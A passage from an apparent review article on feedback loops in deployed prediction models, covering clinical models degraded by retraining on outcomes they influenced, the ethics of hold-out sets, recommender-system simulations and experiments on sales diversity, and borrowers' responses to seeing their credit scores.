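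The main assumption is the effective intervention rate, the share of correctly predicted bad outcomes that clinicians prevent by acting on the prediction. At a rate of 0.05, the program changes the recorded outcome from death to survival for 5 percent of the flagged patients who died. The team tried rates from 0 to 0.75.

They simulated three situations:

- *Retraining.* They divided the records into ten periods, used the model in each period, changed the outcomes and retrained it for the next.
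- *A new model after an old one.* A kidney injury model prevents some injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed within 72 hours. The hospital then trains its first mortality model on the altered records.
- *Two models at once.* Clinicians act on predictions from both models in random order. Each action changes the patient's condition, so the program declares the patient's other predictions invalid.

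In the first two, the team set the alert threshold so that the mortality model flagged 90 percent of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors who do not trigger an alert. In the third, they measured "effective accuracy", the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct.

| Situation | Assumed rate | Measure | No influence from the model | With influence |
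|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, after one update | 5% of flagged deaths prevented | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Retraining, average of all updates | 5% | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Retraining, average of all updates | 50% | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| New mortality model after kidney model | 5% of flagged injuries prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| New mortality model after kidney model | 50% | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
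| Two models, kidney injury | 75% of correct alerts acted on | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Two models, death | 75% | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the model gives false alarms for 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56. The losses levelled off after two or three updates. The 2023 version in *Annals of Internal Medicine* gives the losses as relative percentages. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent after one retraining (the 39 percent is the fall from 0.44 to 0.27) and by 8 to 15 percent for the new model, while effective accuracy fell by 1 to 28 percent for two models at once.

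### What the assumptions contribute

The damage is surprisingly large given that the program prevents only one flagged death in twenty, and a second assumption, which Vaid and colleagues call neglect, may explain part of it. Among patients correctly predicted to survive, the program also changes 1 percent of the outcomes to death, to represent people who get too little attention because there was no alert.

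Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients would die, and the model flags 900 of them along with half of the 9,000 survivors. Treatment saves 5 percent of those 900, or 45 people, but 45 others, all with low scores, die from neglect. To catch 90 percent of deaths again, the hospital has to lower its alert threshold into a range where nearly everyone survives. Specificity then falls by about 10 percentage points with neglect and about 1 point without it, according to a rough calculation that uses bell-shaped score distributions and the original model's accuracy.

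The calculation assumes that the comparison model had no neglect, and it leaves out any damage to how the retrained model ranks patients. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even without neglect. Still, at the lowest rate, much of the reported loss may come from patients the model harmed rather than patients it saved.

The result for two models depends even more on an assumption. At the highest rate, the program marked 5,841 of 23,053 kidney predictions (25 percent) as invalid, and effective accuracy also fell by about 25 percent. Most of that loss follows directly from the rule that an invalid prediction can never count as correct. In practice, treating a patient's kidneys might barely change a prediction about death.

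*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used the opposite label rule in an earlier simulation, with 31,269 patient records from the same Boston hospital. About 10 percent of the patients died. If the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the program recorded a death, on the assumption that the patient received palliative care instead of treatment. With full trust, the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) began at 20 percent and kept rising through repeated updates. A model that was never updated did better than one updated on the altered records, but worse than one updated on clean records. The damage was much smaller when clinicians were more sceptical.

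Full trust is an extreme assumption. If one in five patients who would otherwise have survived died because of a false alarm, mortality would rise from 10 to 28 percent, and a hospital would surely notice. Vaid and colleagues call this earlier work unrealistic for that reason.

False alarms increased in both simulations, although one mostly turns deaths into survivals and the other turns survivals into deaths. A hospital that tracked only false alarms could not tell which of these was happening. Comparing estimated risks with outcomes that the model had not influenced would help, because the retrained models in Vaid and colleagues' simulation tended to underestimate risk, while turning survivals into deaths pushes estimates up.

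Both studies use real patients, with their real features and original outcomes, and add assumptions about what clinicians do and how it affects patients. If a model prevents deaths, the records change by definition. The direction of the error depends on the label rule, and its size depends on rates that a hospital would have to measure.

### Measurements from working hospitals

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that predicts patient deterioration on its medical wards, since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians there about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They took more clinical action when they agreed with an alert.

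Colacci and colleagues judged an effective intervention rate of 0.1 to be the most representative, and used their findings to set up a simulation of retraining. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not. Each retraining changed AUC by less than 2 percent, although the losses accumulated. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss, with AUC falling 9.5 percent after one retraining at half that intervention rate. The two studies used different data and models, and Colacci and colleagues list no assumption like neglect among their settings. Their estimate of the intervention rate has a weakness too, because no one can tell from a chart what would have happened to a patient without the alert.

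They also found that deleting the records the model could have altered, meaning those of patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate, may help. But this could badly distort the risk estimates. In year 1 of the example above, 80 of the 100 flagged patients survive, but only 20 of them survive because of the alert. Deleting all 80 leaves only the 20 patients who died, so test results like theirs would always seem fatal. AUC would not necessarily reveal the problem, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients.

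Randomised trials give better evidence of what alerts do to patients, and their results vary widely. Logan Ellis and colleagues describe two trials of automatic alerts for acute kidney injury. Clinicians changed their treatment in both, but patients did no better. In the first trial, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6 percent with alerts and 8.6 percent without. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports that an early warning system called CONCERN reduced mortality by 35.6 percent in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole groups of patients. Alerts as effective as CONCERN could create a strong self-defeating loop, but alerts like those for kidney injury would hardly create one, since they prevent few deaths.

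Routine monitoring does not separate these cases. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) attributes the declining performance of a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration mainly to changes in patients' characteristics and in how common the outcome is. A model that prevents deaths also makes the outcome less common. *Validation is not enough* (2026), which followed clinical models after deployment, sorts declines in performance into three categories: those due to changes in patients, those due to changes in workflow, and those that occur over time with neither explanation. A decline caused by a model's success could easily be placed in the third category.

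A hospital cannot avoid the problem by never retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 to predict which patients the hospital would admit. A model trained once, on data from 2016 and 2017, had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. The replayed predictions did not affect anyone's care, so the comparison gives an idea of how much retraining can help when a model's predictions have not influenced the records.

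### Keeping some patients' records clean

A hospital can get records that its model has not affected by keeping a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom it calculates no score. These patients receive usual care, and the hospital retrains the model only on them. Liley, Emerson and colleagues first noted the idea briefly in *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* (2021), and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed it. Patients who had a score and went untreated are not an adequate substitute, because clinicians may have had good reasons not to treat them.

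One example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores to lower their risk, so a model retrained on those women would underestimate the danger. Women in the hold-out set would have no score, and their doctors would decide about aspirin in the usual way.

Choosing how many patients to hold out is difficult. If the hospital in the earlier example holds out 10 of its 100 high-risk patients, on average 4 will die, which gives the correct risk of 40 percent. But with so few patients, 2 or 6 deaths would not be unusual. Holding out 100 such patients narrows the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way, though alerts would have prevented about 20 of the deaths in that group.

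Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen hold-out strategy grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the cost is four times as high, compared with eight times as high for a method that leaves a constant average error in the scores. The proof assumes that true risks drift over time, that more training data makes scores more accurate, and that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes. The kidney alert trials show that the last assumption can fail.

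### Is it ethical to withhold a score?

The objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor should use whatever helps the patient, and a hold-out set deliberately withholds a helpful score from some patients for the benefit of others. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) adds that patients in a random hold-out set would not be asked for consent, and that they might reasonably expect a score if one were available. Once a hospital has shown that its model works, it can no longer use the usual defence of a randomised trial, which is that nobody knows which treatment is better. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) compares keeping a hold-out set to running a trial that never ends.

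Chislett and colleagues reply that the alternatives also hurt people. Without clean data, scores can become less accurate for everyone, including high-risk patients whose danger the model now understates. Patients in the hold-out set can still receive any treatment, and their doctors can judge the risk for themselves. Asking for volunteers would solve the problem of consent, but volunteers differ from other patients, which would bias the model. Holding out whole clinics would give everyone in a clinic the same standard of care, but that standard would depend on where people live.

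The strength of these replies depends on the model. Chislett and colleagues find a hold-out set easier to justify for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year, because a family doctor has many other sources of information and usually has time to act. They reject it for the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates every 15 minutes a patient's risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a patient could die if an alert is missing. The intensive-care models that Vaid and colleagues simulated are much closer to the Epic model than to SPARRA. So a hold-out set is hardest to justify where alerts save the most lives, which is also where they alter the records most.

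The objection is weakest when a hospital first introduces a model, because nobody yet knows whether the alerts will help. A hospital group could introduce the model on different wards at random times, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Researchers used this design for a model that predicts emergency admissions in Wales. Until the last ward starts using the model, the hospital group could compare wards with and without it to see whether it saves lives, and could collect records unaffected by it from the wards still waiting.

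### Recording what clinicians did

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record when a prediction influences care. In their simulations, giving the retrained model this information, or removing the affected patients, repaired only part of the damage. Chislett and colleagues doubt that most UK hospitals could keep such records, because a score is often only one of many influences on a decision. Even perfect records would show only who received treatment, and clinicians tend to treat the patients who look sickest. A simple comparison with untreated patients could therefore make a useful treatment look harmful.

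Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses an estimate of how many outcomes the model prevented. For the share of flagged patients who would have died without the model, the formula is

corrected share = observed share − CE/P(A)

CE is the change in the overall death rate that the model caused, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert. Suppose the 100 flagged patients in the example are among 1,000 on the wards, so P(A) is 0.1. The model prevented 20 deaths among the 1,000, so CE is −0.02. The observed share is 20 percent, and the corrected share is 0.2 + 0.02/0.1, or 40 percent, which is the true risk.

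In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. Without the correction, the estimated share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome was off by about 65 percent when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points. But the method assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and that researchers know the effect of the treatment. Estimating that effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influences both treatment and survival, and researchers cannot test whether something is missing. If the effect stays constant, they need to estimate it only once, and a trial that randomised the treatment itself could provide the estimate without a permanent hold-out set.

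## Recommender systems: a replication and a field experiment

A recommender system predicts which products, songs or films a person will choose and shows them those. The company then retrains the system on data that includes these choices. An online shop can test this loop far more easily than a hospital can, because hiding a product suggestion from some customers does them little harm. Research on recommenders offers two kinds of evidence that are rare elsewhere. One team rebuilt another's simulation from its published description, and a retailer ran a randomised experiment on a question that a simulation had already addressed.

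### A simulation in which users become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users of a platform that adds ten new items every round. Each user has fixed tastes, which determine how much she would value each item on a scale from 0 to 1. Every round, she picks the item with the highest score among those she has not yet chosen:

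score = known value × rank^(−0.8)

The rank is the item's position in her list of recommendations. The known value is the part of the item's value that she can judge in advance, which is 98 percent of it on average.

The exponent, which approximates how position affects clicks on real websites, gives the order of the list a lot of influence. An item in tenth place has a weight of 0.16, so she prefers it to the item in first place only if she values it more than six times as much. She already knows almost everything about every item, so the recommender in this simulation affects her mainly by moving items up and down the list rather than by giving her new information.

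Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. One ranks items by popularity. Content filtering matches items' attributes to a user's preferences, matrix factorisation describes each user and item with a few numbers learned from past choices, and social filtering suggests what a user's contacts chose. The other two, included for comparison, are a random order and an "ideal" recommender that ranks items by their true value to the user, which no real company could build.

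The team paired each user with the user most similar to her according to the recommender's estimates. They measured how alike the pair's behaviour was with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two users chose ten items each and four are the same, the index is 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should share some choices, so the team subtracted the index the pair would have had with ideal recommendations. If the pair would have shared two items in that case, that index is 2/18, or 0.11, and the excess is 0.14.

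When the platform trained its recommender only once, halfway through 100 rounds, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When the platform retrained in each of the last 90 rounds, every recommender except the random one raised the overlap above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing. Users with more excess overlap tended to get less value from their choices.

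### A replication that turned on one line of code

Winecoff and colleagues rebuilt this simulation while developing a standard platform for such studies. The original paper described its methods in great detail, but the replication still took months of trial and error, and seemingly minor choices in the code often changed the results a lot. Chaney and colleagues had encountered the same problem and found that unless the program breaks ties between items at random, the random recommender gains an unfair advantage in the early rounds.

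The replication ran 10 rounds of random recommendations, then 90 rounds with retraining after each, and averaged the results over 400 trials. Early on, the team misread how the original had paired users, and matched each user with the person whose true tastes were most similar instead of the person who was most similar according to the recommender. The two versions differ by one line out of hundreds in the team's code.

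When users were paired as in the original study, the replication also found that the recommenders made them more alike than the ideal recommender did. But when users were paired by their true tastes, matrix factorisation and content filtering made them less alike than the ideal recommender did. The original result therefore depends on how users are paired when their similarity is measured.

An invented example shows how one run can support both conclusions. Ana and Ben love jazz, while Cleo loves folk. After a few misleading clicks, the recommender classifies Ana and Cleo as alike and shows them similar lists. Each of the three chooses ten items.

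| Pair | Why they are a pair | Items shared | Items shared with ideal recommendations | Change in Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo | The recommender rates them as similar | 5 | 1 | +0.28 |
| Ana and Ben | Their true tastes are similar | 2 | 6 | −0.32 |

Both measures are defensible. Pairing users by the recommender's estimates shows whether a platform makes the people it groups together behave alike, which is what many critics of "echo chambers" fear. Pairing them by true tastes keeps the pairs the same throughout the run and across recommenders, which makes the recommenders easier to compare. This second method is possible only in a simulation, since a real company never sees anyone's true tastes.

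Each measure also has a weakness. Most of these recommenders learn their estimates from users' choices, so pairing users by those estimates tends to match people whose choices have already overlapped, sometimes by chance. Choosing new pairs after every retraining could therefore raise the measured overlap somewhat even if the recommendations had no influence. With pairing by true tastes, a low overlap may mean that the recommender is bad at finding what both people like. In the replication, for example, random recommendations produced far less overlap than ideal ones.

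Chaney and colleagues also tried pairing users at random, which avoids selecting people who already overlap. Every recommender except the random one still raised the overlap above the ideal level, with popularity raising it most and content filtering least. This is compatible with the reversal that Winecoff and colleagues found, because an imprecise recommender can make people with the same tastes less alike than they should be while making the whole population more alike. The finding that users converge overall is therefore more robust than the finding about users and their nearest neighbours.

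### Narrower individuals or more similar ones?

"Filter bubble" is a common name for the worry that recommendations show people an ever narrower range of content. Winecoff and colleagues compared four seemingly contradictory simulations of this effect. The table is based on their account.

| Simulation | How users behave | What the researchers measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Tastes are fixed | Overlap between pairs of users | Recommendations make users too alike |
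| Mansoury and colleagues | No built-in bias | Shifts in each user's preferences, and differences between men and women | Feedback favours popular items over a minority's interests |
| Jiang and colleagues | Choosing an item increases the preference for it | Change within each user over time | Recommendations alter how fast interests narrow |
| Aridor and colleagues | Users avoid risk and draw conclusions about other items from what they try | Distance between a user's successive choices, and overlap between users | Recommendations prevent narrowing within users but make users more alike |

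Winecoff and colleagues warn against attributing the different results to the biases that Jiang, Aridor and their colleagues gave users, because the four simulations also differ in how they define items, how the recommendations work and what "homogenisation" means. The simulation by Aridor and colleagues is the most informative, since it measured both kinds of change in the same users and found that the two changes went in opposite directions.

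Four invented listeners show how this can happen. Each plays only one genre, ten times a month: the first jazz, the second folk, the third metal and the fourth pop. A recommender then suggests pop hits to everyone, and the first three listeners start dividing their plays equally between pop and their old favourite. Nobody's listening has narrowed, and three of the four now hear twice as many genres. But the average Jaccard index between pairs of listeners, calculated from the genres each one plays, has risen from 0 to 0.42.

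Pop's share of all plays has also risen, from 25 to 62.5 percent. Researchers usually measure this kind of concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.38. The Gini coefficient would matter to a musician outside pop, but a listener who wants more variety would care about the number of genres they hear.

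### A prediction about sales

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, predicted the combination of wider individual choices and more concentrated sales before anyone tested it in an experiment. They studied collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers bought. They argued that these systems could lead people towards hits, and not towards niche products as some commentators expected, because a system that learns from sales cannot recommend a product that has hardly sold.

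They began with a simple model of two products, white and black. Without recommendations, a customer buys white with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer accepts the suggestion with probability r. In the long run, white's share of sales settles at one of two values:

- p(1 − r) + r, if white ends up in the lead
- p(1 − r), if black does

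With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white ends up with 85 percent of sales in about 73 percent of runs and with 35 percent in the rest. The recommender usually makes the favourite more dominant, but in about a quarter of runs a lucky start lets the less popular product outsell it. When customers have milder preferences and the recommender has less influence (p = 0.6 and r = 0.25), white's possible shares are 70 and 45 percent, so sales can also become more equal.

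Fleder and Hosanagar's fuller simulation places 50 customers and 50 products on a map, and customers prefer products close to them. At first, customers know mainly the products near the centre, which stand for the mainstream, and a few near themselves. A recommendation makes a product permanently known to the customer and temporarily more attractive. Fleder and Hosanagar calibrated customers' sensitivity to distance so that the Gini coefficient without recommendations was 0.72, close to published estimates for clothing, music and books.

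They compared a standard collaborative filter with one that gives less weight to products that are popular with everyone. The table shows averages over 1,000 runs.

| Outcome | No recommendations | Standard filter | Filter that discounts popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products a person knows | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products a person buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

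Both filters concentrated sales, although the second did so in only 83 percent of runs. Individual customers bought a narrower range of products with the standard filter and a wider range with the one that discounts popularity. They learned about more products with both filters, which may be why customers feel that recommendations broaden their horizons.

The direction of the effect on sales concentration depended on assumptions about whether recommendations make a product more attractive and what the filters are compared with. If recommendations only inform people, the standard filter raises the Gini coefficient by just 1.4 percent, and the other filter lowers it by the same amount. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either filter would make its sales less concentrated.

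### The retailer's experiment

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; published in a journal in 2019) analysed a randomised experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. Over two weeks in August 2013, 1,138,238 visitors viewed at least one of 82,290 products. The retailer assigned about a tenth of visitors to a panel headed "People who viewed this item also viewed" and another tenth to a version based on purchases. The rest saw no panel.

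Sales were more concentrated with either panel than without one (p < 0.001), and most concentrated with the purchase-based panel. To make the comparison fair, Lee and Hosanagar repeatedly drew random samples from the larger control group. The best-selling subcategory had 5.6 percent of purchases with the purchase-based panel, compared with 2.2 percent without a panel. The top five together had 14.5 percent, compared with 10.0 percent. Across the retailer's 16 departments, every statistically significant change in overall concentration was an increase.

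The results for individuals are much less clear. On average, people who saw a panel spread their views and purchases slightly more widely, but Lee and Hosanagar describe the differences as not statistically significant, although one of their charts marks a difference in purchases as significant at the 5 percent level. Within departments, some of the significant changes were increases and others were decreases. In an earlier conference version, Lee and Hosanagar had stated more firmly that collaborative filtering leads individuals to buy a greater variety of products.

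The experiment was poorly suited to settling this question because only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought a single item, which left little variety to measure. The clearest support comes from films, where individual variety rose and overall diversity fell, both significantly. Shoppers who saw the purchase-based panel bought across more genres, but the leading genre's market share was 11 percentage points higher than in the control group. Lee and Hosanagar chose films as an illustration because film genres are easy to interpret, so this result is weaker evidence than one for the whole shop would be.

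| Outcome | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of all sales | Rises with both filters | Rose with both panels |
| Variety per person | Falls with the standard filter, rises with the other | No clear change overall, a rise for films |
| Total sales | Rise | Purchases per buyer rose 5 percent with the purchase-based panel, with no clear change for the other |
| Market share of less popular products | Falls | Fell, although these products sold more in absolute terms |

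The prediction about the whole market held, but the one about individuals remains largely untested, partly because the simulation could produce either result depending on the filter. The experiment also used a different type of collaborative filter, which looks for similar products instead of similar customers.

The experiment did not test the long-run feedback loop either. The retailer retrained the algorithms every three days, which allowed only about four updates. The algorithms started from 60 days of data for the whole website, and more than three-quarters of visitors during the experiment saw no panel. If the updates also used everyone's data, the visitors who saw recommendations had only a limited influence on later recommendations. The experiment supports the direction of the immediate effect in the simulation, but it does not show that concentration keeps growing as the system retrains.

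### Two simulated years of shopping

More recent work simulates those later rounds. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The program is semi-synthetic because it keeps the real dates and numbers of purchases but generates what people buy. The adoption rate is the probability that a customer picks from the recommender's top 20 product categories. Otherwise, she chooses from a mixture of popular, familiar and random categories. The program retrains the recommender every month for two years.

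Raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 lowered the average Gini coefficient of individuals' purchases by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the algorithm, which the team interprets as greater individual diversity. The Gini coefficient for all purchases rose by up to 28 percent, though one algorithm, a neural network called NeuMF, left it almost unchanged at full adoption. Even within this one simulation, whether customers became more alike depended on the algorithm. NeuMF made them 33 percent less alike, while another algorithm, LightGCN, made them 110 percent more alike.

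The team says the results confirm Lee and Hosanagar's findings. That is fair for total sales, but not for individual diversity, where the experiment found no clear increase.

The two studies also define individual diversity differently. Lee and Hosanagar included everything in the shop when they calculated a person's Gini coefficient, so buying something new lowers it. The Amazon simulation includes only what the person has bought. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and nothing else has a Gini coefficient of 0, which counts as maximum diversity. If she then buys tea once, the coefficient rises to 0.41.

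This affects the follow-up study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added music listening records from Last.fm. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the simulation again suggested that recommendations broaden individual choices, especially in music. But over time, the individual Gini coefficients rose steadily at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

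The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Measured diversity also declined at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. The better way to isolate their effect is to compare people who follow them with people who do not, after the same length of time, as the retailer's experiment did.

The measure could produce such a decline by itself. Suppose a customer buys coffee and one new product every month. After the first month, she has bought two things once each, and her Gini coefficient is 0. After a year, she has bought coffee 12 times and 12 other products once each, and her Gini coefficient has risen to 0.42, although her habits have not changed. A count of different products per person, like the one Fleder and Hosanagar used, would avoid this problem.

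Field experiments have not settled how recommendations affect diversity, because their control groups differ. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz studied an experiment in which Spotify recommended personalised podcasts to some users and the most popular podcasts in their demographic group to others. Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) list this among the studies in which recommendations reduced the diversity of what people listened to. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Holtz also found signs that the personalised recommendations changed what people played in parts of the app outside the experiment. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues could not produce such a change in taste, because it keeps tastes fixed.

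### Do rankings of algorithms carry over?

A company choosing a recommender usually starts with an offline test, which measures how well each algorithm predicts existing records. It might then run a simulation before trying the best candidates on real users. For this to work, the algorithms that do best in one test should also do best in the next.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested the first step by running eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, including the one by Chaney and colleagues. "Online" in the title means performance during a simulation in which simulated users respond and the recommender retrains. No real users took part. In all six environments, offline accuracy predicted how highly simulated users rated their recommendations, but beyond a certain point, gains in accuracy brought only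 small gains in ratings.

The exceptions show what an offline test can miss. AutoRec started barely better than random recommendations but quickly matched the best algorithms after retraining on the responses to its own suggestions. Another algorithm, Bayes MF, was among the best with 100,000 initial ratings but fell behind a similar algorithm with only 1,000.

The most revealing case was a recommender that shows everyone the most popular items. In offline tests, it ranked items about as badly as random guessing. In a simulation where people grow to like what they see often, users came to rate its recommendations well above random ones, because it had changed their tastes. When the researchers kept tastes fixed, the advantage disappeared. The ranking of recommenders therefore depended on the rule for how users behave, and judging by average ratings meant that changing people's tastes counted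 as success.

The offline test was also easier than a real one, because Krauth and colleagues drew their initial ratings at random, whereas a company's records depend on what its previous recommender showed people. Chaney and colleagues point out that such records favour algorithms similar to the previous one. For example, many researchers compare algorithms using data from MovieLens, a film website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, so other collaborative filters will probably do well on its data.

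It is still unclear how well simulated rankings match live ones. Krauth and colleagues cite several studies of deployed systems in which offline and live performance were inconsistent, and one in which a richer set of offline measures did predict live performance. They argue that an algorithm that succeeds in simulation may still fail with real users, but that failure in simulation is strong evidence against it. The second claim is doubtful when failure depends on the behaviour rule. One neural network, CF-NADE, did much worse when users' tastes could change than when they were fixed, so a company would need to know which kind of users it had before rejecting the algorithm.

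### Shared measures, open code and standard tools

Winecoff and colleagues propose that most simulations of recommenders should report a few agreed measures, alongside any new ones that suit the question. For example, Aridor and colleagues included a measure similar to that of Chaney and colleagues, so readers can see that the two simulations agree about convergence between users, even though Aridor and colleagues also found that recommendations prevent each user's choices from narrowing.

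Reporting several measures helps only if each one has a clear meaning, so researchers would still have to choose the right ones. If everyone used the individual Gini coefficient from the Amazon simulation, their results would be easy to compare, but someone's choices could appear less varied after they tried a new product.

With open code, Winecoff and colleagues would have avoided much of their trial and error and noticed the pairing rule sooner. Some teams already publish their code. Krauth and colleagues released their environments and recommenders as a package called RecLab, and Barlacchi and colleagues released the code for their 2026 simulation. Shared code makes a simulation easier to verify, but it cannot show that real shoppers give an item in tenth place a sixth of the weight they give one in first place.

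Standard tools can also spread an error. If twenty teams run their algorithms in the same environment and reach the same conclusion, their results amount to only one test of its behaviour rule. Using several environments, as Krauth and colleagues did, shows which conclusions depend on the rule, but all the rules could still be wrong in the same way.

Chaney and colleagues also suggest that companies record what the recommender showed each user along with what the user chose. Researchers could then begin to separate people's own preferences from the influence of the recommendations. In an early test, weighting the records to correct for that influence made simulated users less alike and better off. A retailer could measure how much of the concentration comes from repeated retraining if it also withheld recommendations from a random group of customers for a year and trained a separate copy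 of its algorithm for each group.

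## How people respond in practice, and whether language models can stand in for them

Rejected borrowers' behaviour is harder to study than online shoppers', and the researchers who simulated recourse mostly invented their behaviour rules. A recourse simulation needs at least five quantities: how many rejected people reapply, how long they wait, how many act on the advice, how much progress they make, and whether they become more likely to repay or only raise their scores. Experiments on credit information provide partial answers. Some researchers now propose replacing the written rules with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, to simulate the applicants.

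### What borrowers did when they could see their scores

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports an experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student lender. In June 2015, the lender began showing customers their FICO score, a credit score that US lenders commonly use, on a password-protected web page. The page also gave two reasons for the score, such as "Number of accounts with delinquency". About 90 percent of the customers, chosen at random, received quarterly emails telling them they could look up their score. The rest got no emails but could still visit the page.

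About half of the emailed customers opened at least one email in the first year. Roughly a fifth visited the page, 8 percentage points more than in the control group. The researchers then compared the two groups' credit records.

| Outcome after one year | Effect of sending emails | Estimated effect of seeing the page |
|---|---|---|
| Had a payment at least 30 days late | −0.7 percentage points (control group: 17.5%) | −9.0 percentage points |
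| FICO score | +0.7 points | +8.2 points |
| Score above 620, a common cutoff for ordinary loans | +0.4 percentage points | +5.1 percentage points |

The last column attributes the whole effect to people who visited the page because of an email, so it is right only if the emails didn't affect borrowers in any other way. One result supports this assumption. Emails that also described the consequences of a low score, or mentioned that other borrowers were improving theirs, worked no better than the plain one.

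An average gain of 8.2 points could come from very different individual changes. Everyone who looked might have gained about 8 points, or the 9 percent who avoided a late payment might have gained about 90 each and the rest nothing. If a lender required 50 more points, nobody would reach the target in the first case and 9 percent would in the second.

The figures for the 620 cutoff are more useful for a simulation with a threshold. Judging by the published score bands, about 15 percent of the borrowers started below 620. If the people who looked because of an email were typical, the gain of 5.1 percentage points could mean that up to a third of those below the cutoff crossed it. The true share is probably lower, because some of the gain must come from people who would otherwise have fallen below 620.

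The response was strongest among borrowers with scores between 600 and 638, the second-lowest tenth of the sample. Their rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points in the other nine tenths. Borrowers in the top eight tenths had little to correct, because only 3 percent of them had a late payment to begin with. In the lowest tenth, most of the overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late, and Homonoff and colleagues suggest that these borrowers' problems were too entrenched for the emails to help much. The pattern resembles the flexible-effort rule of Fonseca and colleagues, in which people close to the threshold are more likely to act, but the experiment set no threshold, and these differences between borrowers are a simpler explanation.

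Specific instructions may have mattered less than the score itself. About 30 percent of the borrowers had reason codes that suggested no action, such as the length of their credit history, and late payments fell among them too. In a follow-up survey, over 90 percent of the control group could tell good credit behaviour from bad on all but one question. The emails did not change that knowledge, but they made people less likely to overestimate their own score. But only 3,511 customers answered the survey, and the reason codes were far vaguer than recourse advice.

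In the same experiment, the effect on late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and was no longer statistically significant after two years, while the effect on scores lasted. A separate group of 37,393 borrowers received only three emails. A year after those emails stopped, their late payments and scores did not differ significantly from those of borrowers still receiving emails. Homonoff and colleagues think many borrowers may have made a single change, such as setting up automatic payments. Borrowers who first looked at their score in the second year showed no significant improvement. A behaviour rule that gives everyone the same chance of acting in every round does not fit this pattern well.

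It is less clear whether the borrowers improved. Paying on time is part of what a lender wants, so the borrowers were not just gaming their scores. But automatic payments can prevent late payments without giving the borrower any more money. Homonoff and colleagues could not see people's incomes or savings, and they acknowledge that some borrowers may have protected their scores at the expense of the rest of their finances.

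### How the written rules compare with this evidence

The borrowers in the experiment were 25 years old on average and already had a loan. None had just been rejected, and nobody gave them a target or promised a loan if they reached it. The results therefore help estimate only some of the quantities a recourse simulation needs.

| Quantity | Rules in the recourse simulations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
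| Who applies again | Everyone, or fewer people after each failure | Fewer than half of unsuccessful US medical school applicants can have reapplied the next year; the credit experiment did not cover applications |
| How long they wait | Usually one round | No direct measurement in the credit experiment; payment behaviour improved most after 12 to 15 months |
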